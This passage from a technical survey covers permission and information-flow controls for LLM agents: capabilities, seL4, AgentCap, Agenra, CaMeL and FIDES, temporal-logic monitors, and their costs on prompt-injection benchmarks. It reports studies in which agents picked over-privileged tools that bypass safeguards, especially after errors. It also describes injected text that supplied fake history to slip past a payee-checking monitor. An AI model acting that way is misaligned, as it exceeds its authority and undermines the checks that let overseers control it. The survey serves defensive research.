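Capabilities are older than Hardy's case. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) counts the supervisor that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966 among the pure capability systems. In that design, every computation has a numbered list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read or execute it. The computation refers to an object by the number of its entry, so it cannot name an object that is not on the list.

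Miller and colleagues dispute three common beliefs about capability systems. The first is that they are equivalent to access control lists, in which each file has a list of the users who may open it. Both appear to record the same matrix of users and resources, capabilities by user and access lists by resource, but the matrix does not show how a program identifies the resource it wants. With access lists, the program supplies a name and the system looks up the right separately. That separation caused the Tymshare compiler's error. In practice, access lists also name user accounts rather than individual running programs, so an agent normally starts with all of its user's permissions.

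Most real capability systems can confine a program, even though programs can pass capabilities to each other. Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds a capability for Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, no right can pass between them.

The belief is true of systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, because a program can send that string wherever it can send data. An ordinary OAuth token is such a string, and anyone with a copy can use it. If a token appears in the text a model reads, any tool that sends text can leak it. The agent's program should therefore attach the token to requests itself and keep it out of the model's input.

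Miller and colleagues use a forwarder to show that access granted through a capability can be revoked, contrary to the third belief. In their example, Alice wants to let Bob use a service, Carol, for a limited time. She creates a forwarder that passes Bob's messages to Carol, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Bob never holds a capability for Carol itself, so if he shares his access with Ted, the switch cuts off both of them.

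### Whether a right can leak

If programs can pass rights to each other, a right might reach a program that should not have it. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied whether this could happen in a general model based on the access matrix. Each command in their model checks whether certain cells of the matrix contain certain rights, and if they do, it adds or removes rights or creates or deletes rows and columns. A right r leaks if some sequence of commands puts r into a cell that did not contain it.

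"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether r can leak. The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Turing used to prove that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish. Each square of the machine's tape gets its own row and column. A right in the cell where they meet stands for the symbol on the square, and another right links each square to the next. Each type of step has its own command. If the command for the final step also enters r, then r leaks exactly when the machine stops.

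The construction needs commands that create new rows because the tape can grow without limit. Without such commands, the matrix can take only finitely many forms, and an algorithm can in principle check them all, though it may take far too long. The question is also decidable if each command makes only one change. As with command filters, designers can choose a restricted system they can analyse.

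The take-grant model, which Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder introduced in the same year, is one such choice. It represents programs and files as points in a graph, with an arrow from x to y labelled with the rights x has over y. If x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has. If x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has. Programs can also create new points and give up rights.

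These rules have a surprising consequence. Suppose Bob may write a file and has "take" over Alice, while Alice has no right over Bob. Alice can still obtain the right to write the file if Bob cooperates:

1. Alice creates a new point N and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Bob takes from Alice the right "grant" over N.
3. Bob grants N the right to write the file.
4. Alice takes that right from N.

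If every point in the graph can act, x can obtain a right over y exactly when some point already has that right and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows, whatever their direction, connects that point to x. An algorithm can check this by following the arrows once, in time proportional to the size of the graph. For graphs that also contain passive objects such as files, the condition is longer, but checking it still takes linear time.

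This analysis assumes that every program will pass on any capability it can. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro object to studies that claimed, from the access graph alone, to prove that capability systems cannot revoke or confine rights. For example, the graph connects Bob to Carol through Alice's forwarder, so the analysis warns that Bob could obtain the forwarder's capability to Carol. But the forwarder's code only relays messages and never gives that capability away. The analysis can therefore give false warnings, but when it finds that a program cannot obtain a capability, that result holds under the model's rules.

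### What the seL4 proofs establish

The theorems above are about models, while the strongest results about a working capability system are for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that uses capabilities to control access to memory and communication. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code meets its formal specification. The code is fewer than 10,000 lines, small enough to satisfy Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be open to complete analysis.

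In 2011 Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about how the kernel handles authority, both based on a policy that lists which components may affect which others. The confinement theorem shows that if the system's capabilities start within the policy, no kernel call can take them outside it. The integrity theorem shows that a component calling the kernel can change only the parts of the system that the policy lets it change. A third theorem, from 2013, covers confidentiality but does not rule out leaks through the timing of events.

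The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the kernel's start-up code and hand-written assembly are correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor need separate control. Someone must also hand out the initial capabilities according to the policy.

If an agent ran on seL4 with access to a single region of memory, the integrity theorem would guarantee that the agent could not change anything outside that region without authority. If the agent also had a capability for communicating with a mail program, the theorem would establish that the policy permits the connection, but not whether the agent should send a particular message to a particular person.

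### Weakening a right as it is passed on

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and each should receive no more authority than its part requires. Attenuation is the rule that a delegated right never exceeds the right it came from. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an exact version for AgentCap, a system they published in November 2026 that issues capabilities for MCP tool calls. A capability there is a signed token. It names an action a and a resource r, allows at most b calls, and expires at time e. If an agent may delegate it, the token also states how many further delegations are possible, d. An agent may derive a new token, with values marked ′, only if

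a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

The same comparison applies at every step, so the last token in a chain permits the same action on the same resource as the first, allows no more calls, and lasts no longer. The chain must end because d falls at each step. But r′ must equal r, so an agent with a capability for a whole mailbox cannot give its helper a capability for one folder. The condition compares each new token only with its parent, so two helpers could each receive the full number of calls unless the system counts their use together.

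A gateway in front of the tools accepts a call only if:

- every signature in the chain is valid, back to the token that the policy engine issued
- every delegation satisfies the attenuation rule
- the token has not expired, and nobody has revoked any token in the chain
- the budget has calls left
- the agent presenting the token is the one it names
- the action and resource match the call

The gateway can check signatures and expiry times from the tokens alone. But a token can be revoked or have its allowed calls used up after it is issued, so the gateway also needs an up-to-date record of revocations and calls. A short expiry time, such as 30 seconds, reduces the harm from a missed revocation because the token soon stops working anyway.

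Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a similar check but have not implemented it. Their capability also restricts the call's arguments. AgentCap's token has no field for arguments because AgentCap checks them before issuing the token, so the trusted software between the agent and its tools must carry the approved recipient into the call unchanged. Jing's single-use credential does not depend on this because it specifies the full arguments.

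### AgentCap's gate

AgentCap's policy engine checks the agent, the request and the session before it issues a token. The tool must be in the policy's catalogue, and the agent's trust score must be high enough. The policy can also require earlier steps or forbid certain combinations of capabilities. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money allows one transfer within 30 seconds, and the agent must already hold a valid token for reading the balance.

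The agent must also declare an intent from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. Injected text can make a model declare any intent, so this check cannot detect an attack by itself. It only prevents the agent from using a token for anything other than the declared purpose.

The argument provenance check addresses the confused deputy problem more directly. The policy writer marks some sources as trusted, typically the user's request and certain fields the application controls, and marks free text from messages and documents as untrusted. The policy writer also lists the sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap records which sources each value came from during the session and rejects a sensitive argument if only untrusted sources support it.

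In the mail example, the recipient would be the sensitive argument. If the user typed Ada's address, the call can go ahead even if the address also occurs in an untrusted message. An address from the user's contact list is accepted only if the policy marks that field as trusted. An address that occurs only in the body of an attacker's message is rejected. The content of the mail is harder to protect this way, because a summary of incoming messages legitimately contains untrusted text.

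AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after every refusal or suspicious result. With the default settings, the score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% each time, to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. Below 0.3, the agent loses all its capabilities. This contains an agent that keeps probing the policy, but a mistaken refusal can also block legitimate work. The bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, and each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to 1. After one mistaken refusal, an agent would need 79 normal results before it could send money.

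Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with prompt injections. AgentDojo contributed 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent 1,054. Each pair of figures gives the result without AgentCap and then with it:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
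| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced completed tasks by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points. Its own checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to give the user a false answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field not marked as untrusted. The policies did not change between models, so these gaps were presumably still there when GPT-5.4 scored zero. Part of the reason for the zero must then be that GPT-5.4 itself resisted attacks that worked on GPT-4o.

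AgentCap may reduce task completion more in ordinary use than it did in testing. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies after reading the task descriptions, whereas a company must write its policy before it knows what its staff will ask for. They also ran each test only once. They describe AgentCap's guarantee as deterministic, meaning that a call reaches a tool only if it satisfies the policy, but they support this with a suite of 593 tests, not a proof. The guarantee also assumes that the policy and its labels are correct. AgentCap does not yet track the origin of data that an agent stores in memory and uses in a later session.

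### What narrow permissions cost

The largest study of the drawbacks of narrow permissions tested operating-system limits, not tokens. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The loosest policy gave the agent full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The middle one removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the network to listed addresses and made most of the file system read-only.

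Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost per task rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna's completion rate fell from 71.9% to 53.9%, and removing administrator rights alone accounted for 15.3 points of that drop.

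These losses are probably larger than a well-prepared company would see. The tasks come from a benchmark that lets agents change anything on their test machine, and nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when an operation failed. The strictest policy also made seven of the 89 tasks impossible, but the other 82 could be solved within it, so most of the failures were avoidable.

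A company can limit an agent's authority by choosing permissions separately for each task. Noyan trained a small language model to read a task description and select from 15 permissions, using 600 invented office tasks. Compared with giving every agent all 15, a fixed set of permissions for each department reduced exposure by 27.9%, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. Adding the model's selection raised the reduction to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, exceeding the 10% limit Noyan had set beforehand for enforcement. An attacker who can influence the task description can also make the model grant too many permissions.

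Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, with more powerful permissions using more of its budget. Borrowed permissions would be returned automatically, unlike the scopes that accumulate through step-up authorization. They have not tested whether agents could complete their tasks within such a budget.

### Agents that choose the broader tool

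Narrow permissions would matter less if agents with broad ones used them sparingly. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had ordinary privileges, and the other three had wider access or bypassed a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent was asked to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It could use the personnel system, which validated and logged the change, or write directly to the database.

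The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of 11 models made such choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Agents chose powerful tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An unreliable service could therefore push an agent towards its most dangerous tools. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably prevent over-privileged choices. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

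The agents may not have known which tools were powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but labels with irrelevant information in the same format did not help.

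On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. The original measure does not count this as over-privileged, even though a second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, in the best case raising the share of scenarios that a model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves nearly half of the scenarios, so a developer who wants to rule out direct changes to the database has to withhold the tool that makes them.

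## Rules that span several calls and track data

Withholding a tool works when the tool is dangerous by itself, but sometimes an agent needs all its tools and only a combination of calls does harm. For example, an agent may have to read a company's private sales report and also send email to customers. Neither ability alone could leak the report, but an agent with both can email it to a stranger.

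A checker that evaluates each call separately will approve the read and then the send, because its policy permits each of them. To refuse the second call, the checker needs a record of the first call or of where the message's text came from. With Cedar, the application would have to supply this information.

### What a monitor can enforce

A simple rule that depends on earlier calls forbids an agent to send anything after it has read a file. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor that enforces this rule with two states. In the first state, the program may perform any operation. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves permanently to the second state, in which it stops the program if the program tries to send.

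Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes the steps of a run as they happen and can only stop the run. Monitors of this kind include Anderson's reference monitor, firewalls and most operating-system checks. Such a monitor sees only one run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. The monitor also can't see future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the policy so far, even if later steps could have corrected the violation.

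Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they state that some bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of a run σ. Then Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ Γ implies that, for some i, no continuation of σ[..i] is in Γ.

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules for which every bad run contains a point after which nothing can make it acceptable. Access control is a safety property because a run that contains a forbidden operation breaks the rule whatever follows. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come however long the customer has waited. It becomes one if the answer must come within a day.

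Safety properties are easy to combine. Two monitors watching the same agent enforce both policies, because stopping a run never violates a safety property. A developer can therefore add a rule about sequences of calls to an existing command filter without weakening it.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied the edit automaton, a stronger monitor that can also suppress or insert actions. Suppose a company requires a log entry for every refund, and an agent tries to issue the refund first. A monitor that can only stop the agent has to refuse the refund, because the agent might never write the entry. An edit automaton can hold back the refund, report success to the agent, and carry out both actions once the agent submits the entry.

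Holding an action back doesn't work if the agent needs its real result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide to undo it. Agents usually choose their next call based on the result of the last one, so a monitor for agents can probably hold actions back only occasionally.

### Why leakage is not a property of one run

A ban on sending after reading is stricter than most companies would want. An agent that has read a sales report may still need to tell a customer when an order will ship. The company wants nothing confidential in the report to affect that message. This requirement, stated exactly, is called noninterference, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why it is not a property of a single run.

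Suppose the agent reads the report and writes to a customer, "Your order ships on Monday." If the agent would have written "Tuesday" had the report shown a loss, the customer can learn from the message whether the company lost money. Nothing in this run looks wrong, because whether the message is a leak depends on what the agent would have written after reading a different report.

For a system without randomness, the requirement is roughly as follows. Let T be the set of all runs the system can produce, and let public(t) be the inputs and outputs of run t that an outsider can observe.

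For every t in T there is a t′ in T with no secret inputs and public(t′) = public(t).

The Tuesday run violates this condition if no run without the secret produces the same message. The condition concerns the whole set T, so Clarkson and Schneider call it a hyperproperty, meaning a property of sets of runs.

Unlike safety properties, such requirements can be violated by restricting what a system does. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that they must not depend on the secret. If somebody restricts the system so that it always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy, although it does nothing it could not do before.

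Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that applies to one run at a time, such as the ban on sending after reading. A less restrictive approach tracks which data went into each message.

### Labels that follow the data

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor of the same name that label every piece of data an agent handles. In the main example, an agent has to take the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and send her the fields once. A document the agent reads along the way might contain instructions to send the full report, use another address or send the fields again.

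A label has three parts: a sensitivity level s, which runs from Public to TopSecret; a set C of categories, such as credentials; and a flag t, which is true if the source is trusted. When an operation uses two pieces of data, Agenra gives the result the join of their labels:

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

If the agent merges the report, which is Confidential and trusted, with a Public text from an untrusted source, the result is Confidential and untrusted. It also belongs to every category that either part belonged to.

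If labels could only become more restrictive, the agent could never send anything derived from the report. The application therefore provides a Sanitize function, which copies the approved fields into a new document that Agenra labels Public. The report remains Confidential. The policy lets only Public data reach the mail tool, so if the agent combines the new document with the report, Agenra blocks the result from being sent.

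The sensitivity label does not restrict the recipient or the number of messages. The policy adds rules for these and for the origin of the text:

- The recipient must be the address that one designated directory lookup returned. If a later lookup returns a different address, Agenra accepts neither for the rest of the task.
- The agent may attempt to send only once. A failed attempt counts, because the message may have left before the failure.
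- The text must come from Sanitize. Public text from another tool does not qualify, even if it is identical.

These rules would be useless if the agent could misstate what it was sending. Agenra therefore stores each tool result under an identifier, and the agent refers to results only by identifier. When the agent asks to send a document, Agenra retrieves the stored text and its label, so the agent cannot pass off the report as the sanitized version.

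### How a wider permission can break a workflow

The limit of one message is an example of authority that the agent uses up. Such limits make a policy harder to change safely. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires an agent to delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy contains two permissions in this order:

1. delete B, once
2. delete A, once

Agenra counts each call against the first permission on the list that matches it and has uses left. If the agent deletes A, Agenra counts that call against the second permission. If the agent then deletes B, Agenra counts that call against the first, and the task is complete.

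Now a developer widens the first permission to cover either A or B. If the agent deletes A first, Agenra counts the call against the widened permission because it comes first in the list. If the agent then tries to delete B, Agenra refuses because the first permission has no uses left and the second covers only A. If the agent instead asks to delete A again, Agenra allows the call under the second permission.

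| Calls, in order | Original policy | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| A, then A | second refused | both allowed |

The wider policy blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one. A developer could easily miss both changes because each deletion is still allowed when it is the first call, and a test that deletes B and then A succeeds.

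No method of choosing which permission to count a call against works in every case. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. The agent first deletes A. If the monitor counts this against the first permission, a later deletion of B will fail, and if it counts it against the second, a later deletion of C will fail. The monitor has to choose before the next call arrives. Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital-media licences. They had also found that widening such a licence can take away something its holder could do before.

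A revised policy therefore has to pass two separate tests. It must exclude every forbidden sequence, and it must keep every sequence that legitimate workflows use. If Adm(P) is the set of call sequences that policy P admits, the second requirement for a new policy P′ is

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′).

This resembles the comparison of two Cedar policies, except that the sets contain whole sequences instead of single requests. Satisfying this condition does not make a policy safe. For example, if a developer keeps both original permissions and adds another deletion of A at the end of the list, the new policy still allows every old sequence but also lets the agent delete A twice.

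### What Agenra proves and what it trusts

Agenra shows that a revised policy still admits every sequence of calls that the old policy admitted by comparing the counters that record how often each permission has been used. It looks for a relation between the old counters and the new ones that holds at the start. Whenever the old policy could count a call against a permission, the new policy must also be able to count it against one, and the updated counters must still satisfy the relation. By induction, the result holds for sequences of any length.

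Some revisions always pass, such as raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, or swapping two neighbouring permissions that never match the same call. For other revisions, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean code checks it. A mistake in the proposal can make the check fail but cannot produce a false certificate.

Shivakumar and colleagues also proved in Lean that Agenra's origin check is correct and that no permission exceeds its limit. A confidentiality theorem states that no message Agenra admits contains data from a Confidential source unless that data passed through a trusted release such as Sanitize. The theorem assumes that the labels are faithful and that the application declares every dependency between values. Its Lean version covers a restricted set of operations. The theorem does not establish noninterference, because an outsider might still learn something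 from the timing of calls.

Unlike Cedar, Agenra compiles its Lean code and runs it on every call, so the proofs cover the functions that make the decisions. Running it takes little time. Tasks of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 for a Python version.

The trusted base is still large. Python code translates the policy, passes each call to the Lean code and starts the tool. The application must declare correctly what each tool does. In one test, a tool made a deletion that its declaration didn't list, and Agenra let it through. Sanitize must remove the secrets, and the directory must contain the right address. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time, and the preservation theorem assumes that outside services return the same results under both policies.

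Shivakumar and colleagues tested the preservation check on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. A separate program that explored every admitted sequence found that 21 revisions preserved all the old workflows and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. It also certified a change from a real application, Dyad, whose developers had raised the limit on free messages from five to ten. That result is limited because Dyad gives back failed messages and renews the allowance after a time, and Agenra's model does neither.

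The authored revisions do not show how often developers would get a certificate in practice. A refusal to certify does not prove a fault, since the check can reject a revision that preserves everything. Agenra then searches all sequences up to a chosen length. On the report task, this took 0.8 seconds for up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, so the search is practical only for small workflows.

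In trials with live models, an agent based on Qwen sent the full report in 15 of 20 attacked runs without a guard. It never did so with Agenra, or with a simpler guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for this task. It completed the task in 5 of 20 runs in each of the three cases. Agenra's advantage over the hand-written guard is therefore that developers can check changes to its rules. These trials provide little evidence about whether it blocks more attacks.

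### Checking recorded runs with temporal logic

Developers can also write rules directly about the order of calls, in a temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five such rules. They cover destructive actions, disabling protections, payments, sending data out and changing device settings. The first is

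□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

Here □ means "at all times", ∀a means "for every a" and ◆ means "at some earlier time". The formula means that whenever the agent does something destructive to an object, somebody must have approved it earlier. This is a safety property, because a destructive action without earlier approval breaks the rule permanently.

Kekatos and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o instead of running agents themselves. They converted the tool calls into a list of events and checked it with MonPoly, an existing program for checking temporal rules. At least one rule flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but the rules also flagged 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%). Interrupting nearly a third of ordinary tasks would be a nuisance, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules to choose which runs a person should review.

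The false alarms occur mostly because the recordings contain no user approvals. AgentDojo gives the agent a single user message at the start, so the user cannot approve an action the agent proposes later, and approved(a) is never true. The rule therefore flags every destructive action, as a simple list of risky tools would. In the banking tasks, where attackers and customers both want to move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

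The recordings also contain no timestamps, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "the user must have consented within the last 24 hours." Kekatos and colleagues tried this rule on a log they wrote themselves. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. This shows that the logic can express the rule, but it doesn't show how well the rule works on real agents.

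Some recordings do include approvals. Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where a simulated customer talks with an agent. In 52.5% of them, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. A rule about approvals could be tested properly on such runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks.

Where AgentDojo does record useful history, a more specific rule is more accurate. One rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account's data:

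□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

Compared with the general payment rule, the specific rule reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary banking runs with GPT-4o. Across all the recorded models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 ordinary runs. It cannot add any, because it flags only payments that the general rule also flags.

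Agents read text written by outsiders, and if that text can enter the record as account data, an attacker can supply the history that a rule about past events requires. In a test of this weakness, the first version of the payee rule stopped flagging 94% of the payments it had flagged before. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the tested attacks got past the new version. It flagged the same ordinary runs as the old one, so a test without an attacker would not have distinguished the two.

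Agenra's rule for Alice's address uses the same idea, since only the designated lookup can supply the address. Both designs still depend on the service that answers the lookup. If a monitor stores state between calls, that state must also be tamper-proof to meet Anderson's requirement.

### Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

The monitors described so far let the model read an attacker's text and then limit what the model can do. CaMeL and FIDES also limit which parts of an agent read the text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes them as a planner that never sees any tool output and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but makes no decisions.

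The planner writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and checks each tool call against a policy that takes into account where the data came from. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), even restricted Python has features that make a plan hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one call at a time. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. When a tool returns data less trusted than what the planner has seen so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

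Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. FIDES can do this as follows:

1. The planner calls the mail tool, and FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarize that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague.

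An instruction hidden in an email can affect the summary but not the choice of tool or recipient, because the planner never reads the email. Before each consequential call, FIDES checks that only trusted data influenced the decision to make it. Before sending data, it can also check that every recipient is allowed to read it.

The two designs differ most when the next step depends on untrusted data. A user might ask the agent to create a calendar entry if an email contains a meeting request. CaMeL's planner can write this condition into the plan before the email is read. The planner in FIDES needs the answer itself, so it queries the quarantined model, which can return only "yes" or "no". One such answer is too short to contain an instruction. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer's screen, warns that a planner could eventually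 extract all the information in a variable through repeated queries. It therefore limits how much information the planner can get this way. CaMeL's plans have a fixed length, which makes it easier to guarantee that a task will end.

Costa and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can guarantee explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly to anyone not allowed to read it. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the data. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would rule out almost every publicly visible call after the agent has read anything confidential.

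Separating the planner from the data does not make the data true. Text in an email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty or false summary. A policy could require the text of a message to be trusted as well, but then the agent could not send summaries of ordinary mail.

### How many tasks the separation costs

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. AgentDojo had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues rejected them after inspection. With the checks off, FIDES still used variables, but 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open a variable and read the attacker's text.

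When there was no attack, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across AgentDojo's four environments, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent under the same kind of policies completed 42%, so hiding untrusted data recovered some of the loss. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Later studies found similar drops in task completion. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, which does not hide data in variables. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from and 83.7% with only the benchmark's own defence. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that, like CaMeL, makes its plan first. Without flow control, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks.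 Flow control stopped those four attacks but reduced completion to 29.0%, mostly because the plans passed untrusted results to tools that accept only trusted arguments.

Better models can prevent only some of these task failures. In FIDES, some failures occurred because the planner confused its variables, which a stronger planner does less often. Others occurred on tasks that the policy is meant to block. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. In the banking and Slack environments, more than 40% of tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on data it has read.

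CaMeL's strict division between planner and reader may not be necessary for comparable results. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to control where data can go and lets a single model do both jobs. On AgentDojo, TACIT completed roughly as many tasks as CaMeL with the same models. AgentDojo counted one attack against TACIT as successful because the agent, though it booked the right hotel, quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user.

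Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the report task on both Agenra and CaMeL's policy engine to compare them. Both gave the correct verdict in all 416 test cases. CaMeL's engine had no built-in way to limit the number of messages or tie the recipient to a lookup, so the researchers had to program these rules. In Agenra the rules are part of the policy, where the preservation check can examine them. The comparison did not include CaMeL's planner, which is kept separate from untrusted text. Agenra does not provide this separation.

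When a policy blocks a call that the user wants, the agent can ask for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats flow control as a way to reduce these requests, because the agent needs approval only for calls that fail the policy. Adding flow control to a basic agent increased the number of tasks it completed without any approval by 9.7%. The paper also presents Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and can look for a plan that satisfies them. The agent must still ask for approval when the user tells it to pay whatever account an untrusted invoice names.

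## Fuzzing and differential testing of permission checks

Cedar's proofs don't cover the Rust program that applications run, and ShellPlan's assume that programs such as `sort` behave in a certain way. Tests have to cover these gaps, but a few hundred hand-written examples would cover very little of them. Both projects therefore also use fuzzing, in which one program generates thousands or millions of test inputs and another checks the results.

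Fuzzing works on software far too large to prove correct. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls working mainly on formal proof for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, which found real bugs in projects with millions of lines of code. The seL4 kernel has only 8,700 lines of C, but proving it correct took about 165,000 lines of proof.

### Generating inputs worth running

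The first fuzzers fed programs random characters and waited for a crash. A shell rejects nearly all such strings at once, so they test little beyond its error handling. A fuzzer gets further with a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid inputs. A tiny grammar for shell commands might have these rules:

- command → simple, or simple `&&` command
- simple → `wc -l` file, or `grep install` file
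- file → `README.md`, or `notes.txt`

The fuzzer starts with "command" and applies a random grammar rule at each step until only text remains, such as `wc -l notes.txt && grep install README.md`. It can then mutate this text, for example by deleting a character or repeating a word. The result is often almost valid, so it may pass the parser's first checks and reach less-tested code.

Many fuzzers also measure which code each input reaches. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, describe this method, called greybox fuzzing. It repeats a simple cycle:

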